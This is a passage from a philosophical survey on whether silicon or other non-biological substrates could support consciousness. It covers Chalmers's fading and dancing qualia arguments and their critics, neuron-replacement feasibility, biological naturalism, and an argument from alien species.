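where L rises with the number of active neurons. As long as L is above −¼, vividness can hold steady at a value of about 0.71 or more. Below −¼ the only steady value is zero, so the loss of one more neuron could make experience collapse. Mogensen replies that they offer no reason to think that vividness obeys an equation like this. Even if it did, H would pass through every value between 0.71 and zero on its way down, so there would still be a stage at which the experience had faded.

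The remaining possibility is that experience fades gradually. Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game, where he sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears shouting fans and has a throbbing headache. Joe, a system about halfway along the series, is in the same situation, but he sees faded pink instead of bright red and cannot distinguish many of the shades that Chalmers can. He hears the crowd as a distant rumble and feels only a mild twinge in his head. Because Joe is a functional isomorph of Chalmers, he still exclaims about the vivid uniforms and may complain about the noise. If judgement depends on how a system functions, he also sincerely judges that his experiences are vivid. Joe is conscious, sober, attentive and perfectly rational, but he is wrong about everything he is experiencing and has no way of finding out.

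Chalmers thinks this is very implausible, because conscious beings who can think about their experiences can generally judge them reasonably well. Experience fades in ordinary life, for instance when someone falls asleep, but the person's abilities fade with it. A drowsy person does not judge that they are wide awake and having intense experiences. In Joe's case, the experience fades while everything else works as before.

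People can be badly wrong about their own experience, as when patients with Anton syndrome, who are blind because of brain damage, insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that these patients have impaired ways of forming beliefs, whereas Joe's work as well as anyone's. Ned Block disputes this in a 2023 book that Mogensen discusses. If Joe's introspection (his examination of his own experience) gives the wrong answer every time, it is misfiring, and it is natural to call that a pathology. Chalmers can say that Joe is healthy only by assuming that health depends on functional organisation alone, and Block is right that this comes too close to assuming the conclusion. Still, whether or not Joe's condition counts as a pathology, nothing he ever does could expose his mistake, whereas further tests could expose a patient's, because a blind person bumps into things.

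If experience neither stops suddenly nor fades, it must last to the end of the series, so Robot is conscious. The same reasoning applies to other replacement parts. Chalmers accepts that a set of water pipes, or a whole population, would have experiences like ours if it had the right organisation.

### Why it is not a heap argument

Replacing neurons one by one resembles the paradox of the heap, or *sorites*. If removing one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, then repeating the step leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* presents the replacement argument in the same form, in which replacing one neuron makes a negligible change and so leaves the person's consciousness the same. Repeating the step until no neurons are left would then produce a silicon brain that must also be conscious. This form of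 the argument is bad because many negligible changes can add up to a large one.

Chalmers allows, for the sake of argument, that experience might decline smoothly from himself to Robot, as a heap dwindles, so his version doesn't assume that each replacement leaves experience unchanged. He objects to the systems in the middle, relying on a separate claim about how wrong a rational being can be. The heap paradox has no equivalent claim, because there is nothing strange about half a heap. The complaint therefore fails as it stands, although Mogensen makes a more careful objection that also involves vagueness.

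### The patient who hears his own voice answer

John Searle had already imagined a patient whose brain is gradually replaced with silicon in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). As the silicon spreads, the patient notices that their conscious experience is shrinking. The doctors hold up a red object and ask what the patient sees. The patient wants to cry out that they are going blind, but hears their own voice say, outside their control, "I see a red object in front of me." The patient has true beliefs about their fading experience but can no longer express them.

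Chalmers replies that the patient's brain could not contain these beliefs. Unless one is a very strong kind of dualist, a new belief must make some difference to how the brain works, even if it never affects behaviour. But each remaining neuron does exactly what it did when the patient was calmly looking at a red object. The chips do what the old neurons did, and Searle would hardly say that the chips are producing the horror. So nothing in the patient's head could be the amazement or the wish to cry out.

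A biological naturalist could answer that beliefs, like experiences, depend on living tissue and not only on how the system works. That would explain how replacing neurons could remove beliefs, but not how it could add new ones, such as the belief that something has gone terribly wrong. Chalmers's reply therefore succeeds against the case of this patient, and the opponent has to return to the case of Joe, who notices nothing.

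Searle also considered the possibility that the silicon would leave the patient paralysed. That may well be the result, but it has no bearing on organisational invariance, because if the patient can no longer move, the chips have not preserved the organisation.

### An apple that changes colour

The argument about Joe does not rule out inverted qualia. Suppose Chalmers sees red and his silicon isomorph, looking at the same thing, sees blue. The systems between them might see various shades of purple. If their experiences are intense when they report an intense colour, and differ when they report a difference between two shades, none of them is wrong about its experience in the way Joe is. Chalmers needs the dancing qualia argument to exclude this possibility.

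Chalmers first marks the points in the series at which the surgeon has replaced 10 per cent of the brain, 20 per cent, and so on. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable steps to lead from one to the other. So there must be two neighbouring systems whose experiences differ enough that a person who had both would notice the difference. These systems differ in at most a tenth of the brain. Chalmers supposes that one is himself, who sees red, and the other is Bill, who sees blue.

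Next, a surgeon builds a copy of the silicon circuit that Bill has and Chalmers lacks, and installs it in Chalmers's head as a backup. The silicon circuit and the matching neural circuit receive the same signals, which keeps them in step, but a switch determines which of them sends signals to the rest of the brain. At first the neural circuit does, and Chalmers sees a red apple on his desk. When someone flips the switch, the silicon circuit does instead. Apart from some disconnected neurons, Chalmers is now physically just like Bill, so the apple should look blue to him. Flipping the switch back and forth would make red and blue "dance" before his eyes.

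But he would not notice, because the silicon circuit sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals that the neurons would have sent. He would not start or exclaim, and his attention would not waver. He could stare at the apple while his experience of it turned from red to blue and believe that nothing had changed. Chalmers found this harder to accept than Joe's mistake, because the change is so large and sudden.

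He adds that if experience depended on the brain's molecules as well as its functional organisation, the colours we experience might be dancing now, because the molecules move about and get replaced all the time while the organisation stays much the same. We dismiss this idea because we assume that an attentive person can notice a large change in their own experience, but anyone who accepts dancing qualia has given up that assumption.

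Chalmers acknowledges some gaps in the argument. If the surgeon swapped half the brain at once, critics could say that the switch created a new person, who would have nothing to compare the new experience with. With smaller swaps, a very mild inversion remains possible, such as dark red for a slightly darker red, because the person might not notice it. A circuit that runs much faster or slower than the original would not work as a backup, so a difference in speed might in principle affect experience. Chalmers regards these possibilities as coherent but arbitrary, since it is unclear why the laws of nature would allow small inversions but not large ones.

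The dancing argument also works against absent qualia, in which case experience switches from vivid to faint and back. Chalmers originally considered it the stronger of the two arguments, but Mogensen notes that Chalmers now prefers the argument about Joe.

### A change of experience without an experience of change

Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) give one reason to prefer Joe's case in *Let's Dance!*, where they argue that the dancing argument confuses a change of experience with an experience of change. They call the person with the switch Bob. The whole system is CarboBob, who sees a red apple, when the biological visual cortex is connected, and SiliBob, who sees a blue one, when the silicon cortex is connected. Each flip of the switch therefore changes the experience, but it does not follow that either CarboBob or SiliBob experiences a change, as the dancing argument requires.

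They suspect that some of Chalmers's wording misleads readers, such as a remark in another paper that the colours dance before the system's "inner eye". This suggests that a small observer in the unaltered part of the brain watches colours arrive from whichever cortex is connected. Such an observer would see the apple change. But no such observer exists, and the visual cortex is part of what does the seeing.

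Van Heuveln and colleagues then argue that no one could experience the change. To notice that the apple has turned blue, SiliBob must remember that it was red. Remembering how something looked uses some of the same machinery as seeing it, and that machinery is now silicon. So SiliBob both sees and remembers a blue apple, and as far as he can tell, it has always been blue.

They support this with a more extreme case, in which each flip of the switch destroys Bob's whole brain and instantly creates a copy in the other material. The new SiliBob would be the same even if CarboBob had never existed, so there is no reason to expect him to know what CarboBob's experiences were like. This case is less persuasive, because Chalmers limited the swap to about a tenth of the brain to avoid the suspicion that the switch creates someone new.

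The point about memory is better because it shows that someone could fail to notice the change without misjudging their current experience. If CarboBob and SiliBob are one person, the only mistake is about how the apple looked a moment ago. That is a smaller mistake than Joe's, but it still raises a problem. If a change of material can alter both an experience and the memory of it, none of us can be sure that the sky looked the same shade of blue yesterday. The objection also doesn't affect the fading argument, since Joe is wrong about what he is experiencing now, not about what he remembers.

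### Bronze, gold and borderline experience

Mogensen tries to answer the fading argument without supposing that Joe is mistaken about anything. He starts from a biological theory on which an experience is a particular pattern of activity across a whole brain. As the surgeon replaces neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear whether it is still a pattern of *brain* activity.

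He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace it with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some stage there is no fact of the matter about whether a bronze of Aristotle stands on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of anyone else. In the same way, there may be no fact of the matter about whether Joe has the full, vivid experience of the basketball game, but he definitely has no other experience, such as seeing faded pink. So no one in the series is both definitely conscious and wrong about their experience. Experience also doesn't stop at any particular neuron, because the boundary is vague.

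Many philosophers, including Chalmers, find it hard to believe that experience could be indeterminate in this way. It seems that either there is something it is like to be Joe, however faint, or there is not. Mogensen answers that "brain activity" is obviously a vague term, so anyone who thinks experience is a kind of brain activity should expect borderline cases. Insisting that experience has a sharp boundary comes close to assuming the biological theory is false. Evolution also led from single cells to human beings by small steps, and it is hard to believe that any single step switched experience on.

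Some philosophers think that even vague words have sharp boundaries, which we cannot discover. On their view, the loss of one particular neuron would end Joe's experience. Mogensen thinks this is less absurd than it sounds. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" repeatedly in pencil, each time more faintly, until the pencil leaves no mark, the last legible line still describes bright yellow socks. What Joe's experience represents might likewise stay vivid until the experience ends, even though the brain activity that carries it fades gradually.

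Suppose that, instead of replacing neurons at random, the surgeon first replaces all those that carry visual information and leaves the rest alone. On a biological theory, we would expect Joe to hear and smell the game but see nothing, while insisting that he can see. He would again be enormously mistaken about his own experience, so the fading argument would apply again.

To prevent this, Mogensen needs an assumption he calls *neural holism*, which holds that the parts of the pattern that carry sound or smell produce experience only as parts of a whole pattern of brain activity. If Joe's overall pattern counts as brain activity, he has the complete experience, including vision. If it does not, he has no experience at all. If it is indeterminate whether the pattern counts, it is indeterminate whether he is experiencing anything.

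In the working-paper version, *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), Mogensen calls his reliance on this assumption "the greatest weakness" of the response and says that he goes back and forth on whether he believes it. The assumption has the strange consequence that replacing neurons with working substitutes could threaten a person's hearing when destroying them would not. If a stroke destroys someone's visual neurons, the person goes on hearing, because the remaining neurons form a complete pattern without vision. But if a surgeon replaces the same neurons with perfect chips, it may become indeterminate whether the person hears anything, even though every neuron involved in hearing is intact.

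Rejecting holism, however, creates its own problems for Chalmers. He accepts a form of it himself, with some caveats, because it helps to explain why a person's experiences at one moment belong together. Those who reject it often prefer theories like the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's, on which activity in a small region at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. On such a theory, even a person with a healthy brain might have visual experiences that introspection never reveals. The case against Joe depends on the assumption that rational people are generally right about their experience, and this possibility undermines it.

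### Whether to trust what people say during the swap

*Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel, 2020) challenges the same assumption with an objection originally directed at a practical proposal. The philosopher Susan Schneider suggests testing whether silicon can support experience by replacing someone's brain with silicon chips, a small part at a time. After each replacement, the person examines their own experience and reports any loss. If they have reported none by the end, the chips pass the test.

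Schneider designed the test for people who would not believe a fully silicon person who claimed to still be conscious. Udell and Schwitzgebel ask why these people should believe the reports made during the replacement, since the last few systems before the end are also almost entirely silicon. If genuine introspection cannot be wrong, a doubter will ask whether the partly silicon person is really introspecting or only producing the same words. If introspection can be wrong, a doubter has good reason to think that it would be wrong here.

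They explain why with a deliberately simple model. Suppose that one module in the brain handles introspection, and that it checks for experiences by sending queries to other regions. A surgeon replaces the region that normally produces the feeling of thirst with a chip. A good chip will respond to a query with the same signal that the neurons would have sent, so the module will produce the judgement that the person feels thirsty whether or not the chip produces any feeling. Real introspection is surely more complicated, but any process that depends on signals from the replaced part will have the same problem.

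In his blog post *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), Schwitzgebel argues that the fading argument is supposed to persuade people who are undecided about whether Robot is conscious, and who therefore don't trust Robot's reports. They do trust Chalmers, at the other end of the series. For the systems in between, such as Joe, they could extend their trust in Chalmers down the line or their mistrust of Robot up the line, and nothing in the set-up favours either choice. Schwitzgebel compares the dancing qualia case to looking at a red tree through a device that turns its light green. Anyone with good eyesight would call the tree green, and their mistake would not be surprising.

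Chalmers could fairly reply that he does not treat Joe's words as evidence, because Joe is conscious by hypothesis and the argument relies on a general truth about conscious, rational beings. But we know that truth from people with unaltered brains. If silicon does not support experience, Joe's introspection receives misleading signals from every replaced part, and it would be remarkable if he judged correctly. Schwitzgebel (2026) notes in *AI and Consciousness* that the processes behind the reports are bound to produce the same reports whether or not consciousness remains. Carrying out the experiment would not help, since we already know what the subject would say.

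### The price of saying no

Chalmers calls the two thought experiments a plausibility argument and does not claim that they prove organisational invariance. They do show that it is harder to deny than one might have expected, because anyone who thinks that silicon would lack experience has to give some account of Joe.

The reply that concedes least is to admit that Joe is wrong about his experience and explain why. This means giving up a close link between experience and judgement, at least for brains with replaced parts. Block and Schwitzgebel accept this, and Schwitzgebel's model shows that the resulting mistakes could be explained. Someone with no settled view may still find the link more believable than the idea that material matters by itself, and the argument has some force for that person. It should do little to persuade a biological naturalist, whose view that experience depends on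 more than organisation already implies that judgement could fail to match experience.

Even if one accepts the argument, the principle covers only functional isomorphs. It does not imply that a computer with some other organisation would have experiences, however intelligently it behaved. The principle could also be true even if silicon brains were impossible because the laws of nature allowed only neurons to do what neurons do.

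## Whether any other material could do what neurons do

The replacement argument depends on the assumption that a chip could do a neuron's job, which many of its critics doubt. Some think only something very like a neuron could have all of a neuron's effects. Others think even the right effects might not be enough, because experience also needs a certain kind of mechanism, a living body, or a form of computation that cannot move from one material to another.

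### What a replacement would have to do

In Zenon Pylyshyn's early version of the thought experiment, from 1980, each chip only had to keep the "input-output function" of the cell it replaced. That seems manageable if a neuron just adds up incoming signals and fires when the total is high enough, but Cao (2022) argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* that a neuron does much more.

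Nitric oxide is one difficulty in replacing a neuron with a chip. Most chemical signals in the brain act on receptors at the surface of a cell, but nitric oxide passes through cell membranes and acts on structures inside. The chip would therefore have to respond to the gas throughout the space the neuron had filled. If the neighbouring cells were chips too, an engineer could simulate the gas, but each chip would still need to register how much of it had reached every point in that space. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth considers the number of detection points infeasible.

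Astrocytes, a type of glial cell, help to regulate the connections between neurons, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, including startle responses. Blood flow also affects neurons. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between them. Some of a neuron's spikes (brief electrical pulses) may help to keep the cell healthy. Seth cites a 2023 study in which spikes protected neurons from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. A chip that replaced a neuron would have no such compounds to clear, so it would not need these spikes for itself, but leaving them out would still affect the cells around it.

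Neurons also change themselves as they work. Cao counts these internal changes among a neuron's outputs, because they alter how it will respond next time. A chip that matched all of a neuron's present responses would soon respond differently from the neuron unless it also changed in the same ways.

These jobs are so entangled because evolution reuses whatever is already there, and other parts then come to depend on each new use. Having the chip simulate all the chemistry may not get round the problem, because simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes an enormous amount of computation. Cao suggests that some simulations may be physically impossible in the time and space available, even though a computer could run them in principle.

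Cao's argument is still functionalist, because it treats the brain's material as important only for its effects. The brain's greyish-pink colour has no function, but Cao thinks a green brain that worked exactly like ours is probably impossible, because no set of materials that looked green would also have all the right effects. The argument is also compatible with organisational invariance, which does not claim that isomorphs can exist in other materials.

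Chalmers can therefore keep the principle, but it is much less interesting if nothing except a brain can have a brain's organisation. The argument for it also weakens. Joe, the half-silicon spectator with faded experience, was a problem for biological naturalists because they had to explain how he could be so wrong about his own mind. If the laws of nature rule Joe out, biological naturalists no longer have to explain this. Seth adds that it is hard to learn about the actual world by imagining things that probably cannot happen in it.

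### How close is close enough

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, objects to the idea of a perfect functional duplicate because functional similarity comes in degrees. If one process in the replacement takes a millisecond longer, or two parallel processes are slightly less well synchronised, the system is doing something slightly different. There is no natural point at which such differences stop counting. As the surgeon replaces more neurons, the small differences add up, and experience might change "First a little, then a lot."

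Chalmers replies that a close approximation is good enough. Brains are noisy, so any operation has a range of possible results, and if the chip's result falls within that range, the neuron could have produced it too. Godfrey-Smith answers that this works for a single operation but not for a long series. A neuron's own activity keeps changing it, so it never responds to the same stimulus in quite the same way twice, and small differences between the chip and the neuron compound.

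But a brain's own noise compounds too, so if someone could live the same week twice, the two resulting brains would also differ. The chips would matter if they made a brain drift further than that, or in a direction no ordinary brain would take. Nobody knows whether they would, and the answer probably depends on how good the chips are.

There is also some reason to think that brains don't need an exact match. In a passage that Cao quotes, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta compares the brain's useful patterns to the spiral of a tornado, which keeps its shape while the air in it constantly changes. Living cells may be crucial to such a pattern even if it survives many changes in them. The model crustacean circuits, which produced one rhythm with hundreds of thousands of different settings, are a small-scale example. Cao accepts that other materials may be able to reproduce narrow capacities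 under restricted conditions, and notes that artificial networks have had striking success with some of them. She doubts that other materials could reproduce the whole collection of states and processes that make up an ordinary mental life.

### Predicting activity from a wiring diagram

How much biological detail matters is partly an empirical question. Researchers can build a model that leaves out most of the detail and see how well it predicts what a real nervous system does.

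In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a computer model of the fruit fly brain from a map of an adult fly's central brain, which contains more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million connections. Every neuron in the model followed the same rule. It added up its inputs, let the total leak away over time, and fired if the total crossed a threshold. The map determined how strongly one neuron affected another, and the neuron's predicted transmitter determined whether it excited or inhibited its targets. The researchers tuned only one number, the effect of a single synapse. They left out glia, diffusing chemicals and the differences in shape between neurons.

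The team then switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and recorded which others became active, including those that make a fly extend its proboscis to feed. They compared the results with experiments on living flies, some of which used light to activate particular neurons. About nine in ten of the predictions they could check were correct. They also used the model to identify a known circuit that flies use to groom their antennae. Both behaviours are short and fairly fixed, and most of the predictions were about which neurons take part, not about exact timing. Still, the model made these predictions without including a great deal of the biology.

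Results were less encouraging for the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons and whose wiring diagram biologists have had since the 1980s. Francesco Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons one at a time while recording activity throughout the worm's head, to measure how signals travel between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals differed from what models based on the wiring predicted. Some neurons affected others to which they had no direct connection. Neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that drift between cells, were part of the explanation, and some acted in less than a second. Many of these effects were missing in mutant worms that could not release neuropeptides normally. The measured map of signals also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did.

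Two studies from 2025 suggest that wiring alone does not determine neural activity. Sophie Dvali and colleagues compared the worm's signalling map with its wiring and found that the two divide the neurons into different groups. Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied model networks that had identical wiring but neurons with different properties, and found that the wiring often did little to constrain the activity. Recordings from a small number of the neurons removed most of the uncertainty.

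The wiring diagram therefore leaves out too much detail for some purposes, and Cao is right that signals outside the synapses matter. But the worm's diagram was missing a set of molecules and the receptors that detect them, and a better model could include both. These experiments show what a replacement would have to reproduce, but not that only living cells could reproduce it.

Seth approaches the question more generally, using the idea of causal closure. A level of description is *causally closed* if intervening on finer details gives no more control over what happens at that level than intervening at the level itself. Engineers design computers to be closed, so a programmer can ignore the voltages in the chips. Researchers have recently developed measures of closure that they could apply to brains. If some level well above the molecules turned out to be closed, a substitute would only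 need to match the brain at that level. Seth expects closure in brains to be partial at best.

### Glass, iron and comb jellies

Ned Block argues in a 2025 paper, *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, that a substitute matching everything a brain computes might still lack experience. He distinguishes a role from its realiser, the thing that fills the role. Fragility is a role, since a fragile thing breaks when struck. In glass, the realiser is a disordered arrangement of molecules, and in cast iron it is a network of tiny cracks. Computational functionalists hold that consciousness is like fragility, and that anything with the right computational role has it. Block thinks consciousness could instead depend on the processes that carry out the computation in animals. A substitute could then perform the same computation without being conscious, just as glass is fragile without having tiny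 cracks.

Block's candidate is the way nervous systems repeatedly convert electrical signals into chemical ones and back. Within a neuron the signal is mainly electrical, and between neurons it is usually chemical. The evidence that this might matter comes from the earliest animals. Sponges have no nervous system. Comb jellies, which are soft, transparent sea animals, have a nervous system that uses only electrical signals during at least one stage of life, except where it meets the sense organs and muscles. A 2023 study of chromosomes suggested that comb jellies, not sponges, were the first animals to branch off. All the animals that people seriously consider conscious, from insects to mammals, belong to lineages that use both kinds of signal.

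This is thin evidence, as Block admits. On the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape, Block called the idea a speculation and mentioned newer findings that may count against the 2023 result. He also described comb jellies as an evolutionary dead end, but they have survived for more than half a billion years. They are only one lineage, and there could be many reasons why they did not develop complex brains.

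Godfrey-Smith suggests that a purely electrical nervous system would be fast but might be hard to rewire through experience, because much of an animal's learning consists of changes to its chemical synapses. A purely chemical one could work in simple animals but would be slow. Any animal with a large, quick and adaptable brain would therefore almost inevitably use both kinds of signal, whether or not the mixture had anything to do with consciousness. Godfrey-Smith also sees nothing in the mixture that would help explain why there is conscious experience at all.

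Godfrey-Smith's own candidate is the slow, widespread electrical rhythms that an EEG picks up. These depend largely on ion movements too weak to trigger a spike. In one experiment, researchers showed fruit flies a large object and a small one that flickered at different rates. Each fly's brain activity reflected the flicker of whichever object it was attending to. Flies normally prefer the larger object, but they attended more to the smaller one after the researchers used light to activate a reward circuit in connection with it. Its flicker then synchronised with a faster rhythm, of 20 to 30 cycles a second, that the fly's brain produces by itself.

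A rhythm that spans the brain can be affected by sight, touch, mood and tiredness at once. Godfrey-Smith thinks this fits how an experience combines many things in a single overall feel. This gives his proposal more explanatory content than Block's. However, the fly experiments concern attention, and a fly could attend to something without experiencing it. Block has also asked why flickering electric lights do not noticeably disturb our experience if these rhythms are so important. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question and leaves it open.

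Neither Block nor Godfrey-Smith thinks the material has to be biological. Block said on the Mindscape podcast that neurons might be able to use different ions, or even some form of silicon, provided the mechanisms were similar. Godfrey-Smith thinks an artificial system could be conscious without being alive, but only if its hardware itself had brain-like activity and did not merely model it. Block sees no reason to favour the computational view over the biological one, and would give each a probability of 50 per cent.

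### A dilemma for claims about the realiser

A blog post on Block's paper, *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), raises a difficulty for every proposal of this kind. Whatever realises a role also has a role of its own at a lower level. Chemical synapses, for example, inhibit neurons and change with learning. If synapses matter to consciousness because of such effects, anything else with the same effects should do just as well, and the claim about biology becomes a claim about function at a finer level of detail. It is hard to see how anyone could find out that synapses mattered for any other reason. The post sums up the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's reaction as "Where's the mechanism?" and agrees with it.

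Many biological naturalists accept the first option. According to IAI's *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, biological naturalism claims that what a system does depends on its physical make-up in ways that matter to having a mind. It does not claim that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, and differ only in whether they are conscious. Seth is also content for finer-grained functions to underlie the special properties of living matter, and writes that "Life would still matter" in that case.

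This answer is reasonable, and it still leaves a disagreement with computational functionalists, because some of the finer-grained functions may not be computational. But it means that biological naturalists now have to explain which functions matter and why a coarser description leaves out something that experience requires, beyond pointing out that brains are made of cells and computers are not.

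The second option is slightly less hopeless than the dilemma suggests, because a theory can name a mechanism and connect it to known facts about consciousness. The biochemist Nick Lane, whose work Seth discusses, proposes that electrical fields produced by mitochondria, the structures that release energy in cells, contribute to conscious states, and that anaesthetics work by disrupting these fields. Researchers can test whether anaesthetics do this. Even if they do, the evidence would have the same drawback as evidence from a drug that makes a shy person bold, because anaesthetics also change the brain's organisation as well as its chemistry.

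### Staying alive

Seth makes the most detailed case that consciousness depends on life. His argument begins with a theory of perception called *predictive processing*. The brain has no direct access to the world, so it constantly guesses what is causing the signals from the senses. It compares the signals it expects with those that arrive and uses the difference, or prediction error, to improve the guess. On Seth's account, our experience is the content of these guesses.

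The brain makes similar guesses about the inside of the body, but mainly to control it. When someone stands up, their blood pressure has to rise briefly or they will faint. Seth suggests that emotions and moods are how this kind of prediction feels. That would explain why they feel good or bad, whereas in vision we mostly see objects in space.

This kind of regulation extends down to single cells. A neuron has to maintain its own boundary and keep replacing its components, a process of self-production that biologists call *autopoiesis*. A car factory, by contrast, makes cars but not itself. Seth sees no clear division here between what a living system does and what it is made of.

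The *free energy principle* is supposed to join the two ends of this story. To stay alive, an organism must keep to the small range of states in which it can survive. It cannot directly measure how improbable its present situation is, but it can reduce a related quantity, its free energy *F*, which sets an upper limit on that improbability:

*F ≥ −log p(s)*

Here *s* stands for the organism's sensory signals and *p(s)* for their probability under its model of the world. The right-hand side gets larger as the signals become less expected. Under some simplifying assumptions, reducing *F* amounts to reducing prediction error. Seth concludes that a cell maintaining itself and a brain perceiving the world may be doing the same thing in some physical sense, though he acknowledges that the meaning of this equivalence is much disputed.

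Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the conclusion but not this argument for it. Animals do not act to make their sensations predictable. A male funnel-web spider can live for years in its den, where little surprises it, but it has to leave and face great uncertainty to mate. Males that always avoided surprise would leave no offspring. Corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea, and the timing matters a great deal, but a coral never receives any signal about the outcome. Both cases count against treating prediction as the purpose of everything living things do, but not against the narrower claim that perception works by prediction.

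Seth writes that conscious AI requires computational functionalism to be true. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* reports that two other respondents, Leonard Dung and David Reichert, reject this in separate responses. Someone can deny that computation is enough for consciousness and still think that an artificial system could have the other properties consciousness requires. Integrated information theory is one such view, since a nonliving system could have the physical causal structure it requires.

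Seth's positive argument also does not show that only living things can have experience, though he may well be right that human experience makes sense only in the light of our need to stay alive. Human hands make sense only in the light of our evolutionary history, but an engineer can still build a gripper. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* similarly argues that a simulated process may differ physically from bodily regulation and still serve a similar function, so the difference alone does not show that biology is necessary. Seth himself says that the claim that we can understand consciousness only by understanding living systems is easier to defend than the stronger claim that consciousness depends on life. He also concedes that his whole case "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether".

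### Computation that cannot leave its hardware

Someone can believe that the brain computes and still doubt that its computations could run on anything else. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has called ordinary digital computation "immortal" because a program can outlast any machine that runs it. This immortality takes energy, since the hardware must keep correcting errors so that every 1 remains a 1. Brains use very little energy, so Seth infers that any computation they perform is probably "mortal", meaning that it relies on the peculiarities of one piece of hardware and cannot be separated from it.

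In *On biological and artificial consciousness*, Milinkovic and Aru develop a view of this kind, called biological computationalism, which they place between the two established camps. They describe three features of computation in brains. It is hybrid, because discrete events such as spikes occur within continuously changing voltages and chemical concentrations. It has no separable levels, because activity across a whole network and processes inside its cells affect each other, so no layer of software can be separated from the rest. It is also shaped throughout by the brain's limited energy supply. On this view, the physical process in a brain is itself the algorithm, rather than a means of carrying out a separate one.

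In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson showed that silicon can behave like this too. He used an artificial form of natural selection to configure reprogrammable chips for various tasks. Some of the evolved configurations relied on where their components lay relative to the chip's power supply, and others worked only at certain room temperatures. Seth cites the chips as a case in which function depends on physical details. They are also evidence that such dependence is not unique to living things and can arise wherever selection is free to use whatever works.

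Milinkovic and Aru do not insist that a conscious machine be made of carbon. If they are right, building one would require the right kind of physical system, not just the right program. The argument from energy is less convincing. It shows that brains do not work like digital computers, but it does not rule out a less efficient machine achieving the same result. The blog post *biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) adds that energy limits affect all computing technology and will probably change how engineers design it, though the author doubts they will copy biology exactly.

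### Minds made of something else entirely

Pober and Schwitzgebel accept that the replacement argument fails. They think Cao, Godfrey-Smith and Block have shown that only another biological neuron could probably do everything a neuron does. Since that bears mainly on humanlike experience, they offered a different argument in 2026 for consciousness in other materials:

1. The universe contains at least a thousand different behaviourally sophisticated species.
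2. These species have substantially different substrates.
3. Some of the species with substantially different substrates are conscious.
4. So consciousness is possible in substantially different substrates.

Pober and Schwitzgebel call a species behaviourally sophisticated if it can pursue goals, communicate and cooperate in complex ways, whether or not it is conscious. Their argument requires only a thousand such species in total, or one for every billion galaxies, since the observable universe contains about a trillion. In one recent survey of scientific estimates, the median was more than one technological civilisation per galaxy over the galaxy's lifetime. Some astrobiologists think we may be alone, however, and if we are, the argument's premise is false.

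The second premise relies on chemistry. Life on Earth builds its proteins from twenty amino acids. Even with the same chemical elements, about 10⁵⁴ sets of amino acids are possible, and a partial search found thousands that do as well as ours by certain measures. Life elsewhere might also use other elements. Silicon forms many more stable compounds in sulphuric acid, which occurs in the clouds of Venus, than in water, so organisms there might use it alongside carbon. Researchers have already got a bacterial protein to bond the two elements. But silicon probably could not replace carbon as the backbone of large molecules, because it forms chains only in extreme cold and needs high temperatures for the other reactions.

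Complex behaviour has further requirements, such as a large body with specialised cells and some way to send fast signals that change with experience. Pober and Schwitzgebel see no reason why only our chemistry could meet them. Even on Earth, the nerve cells of molluscs often have fibres that both receive and send signals, whereas vertebrate neurons mostly use separate fibres for each.

The third premise is the most controversial. It rests on what Pober and Schwitzgebel call the Copernican Principle of Consciousness. Astronomers assume, unless they have evidence to the contrary, that the Earth does not occupy a special place in the universe. Pober and Schwitzgebel likewise assume that we are not specially privileged with respect to consciousness among behaviourally sophisticated beings. We would be strikingly lucky to be conscious if only 2 per cent of such species were, and less lucky if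 20 per cent were. Out of a thousand such species, 20 per cent is two hundred, and it would be odd if all two hundred happened to share our chemistry.

One objection to the appeal to luck is that only conscious beings can wonder whether they are lucky to be conscious, so anyone who asks will be conscious, however rare consciousness is. Our own case is therefore weaker evidence of how common consciousness is than a random sample would be. But Pober and Schwitzgebel also give a reason that does not depend on luck. If some sophisticated species were conscious and others were not, we would expect the others to lack some important ability, and there is no sign that species with a different chemistry would always lack one.

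A biological naturalist could also accept the whole argument, because all the species in it evolved and presumably grow, feed and maintain themselves. Seth explicitly allows that life need not be based on carbon, so conscious aliens with silicon in their proteins would be consistent with his view. They would contradict only the view that experience requires the particular molecules found on Earth.

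The argument therefore leaves open whether computer chips could support consciousness, and Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about this. Pober thinks we should assume that a material cannot support consciousness until we have a reason to think it can, and the argument from aliens gives no such reason for the chips in today's computers. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we accept that a wide range of materials could support consciousness, it is arbitrary to exclude silicon. To justify excluding it, someone would have to show either that chips cannot support behaviour as sophisticated as the imagined aliens', or that silicon has some other disadvantage compared with carbon.

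## When a physical system counts as carrying out a computation

The dispute about silicon assumes that a chip either has the right organisation for a mind or lacks it. If a chip, a brain and a rock all had every organisation, depending only on how someone described them, organisation could not explain why the brain has experiences and the rock does not. Computational functionalists face this problem most directly, because they have to say when a physical system *implements*, or carries out, a computation.

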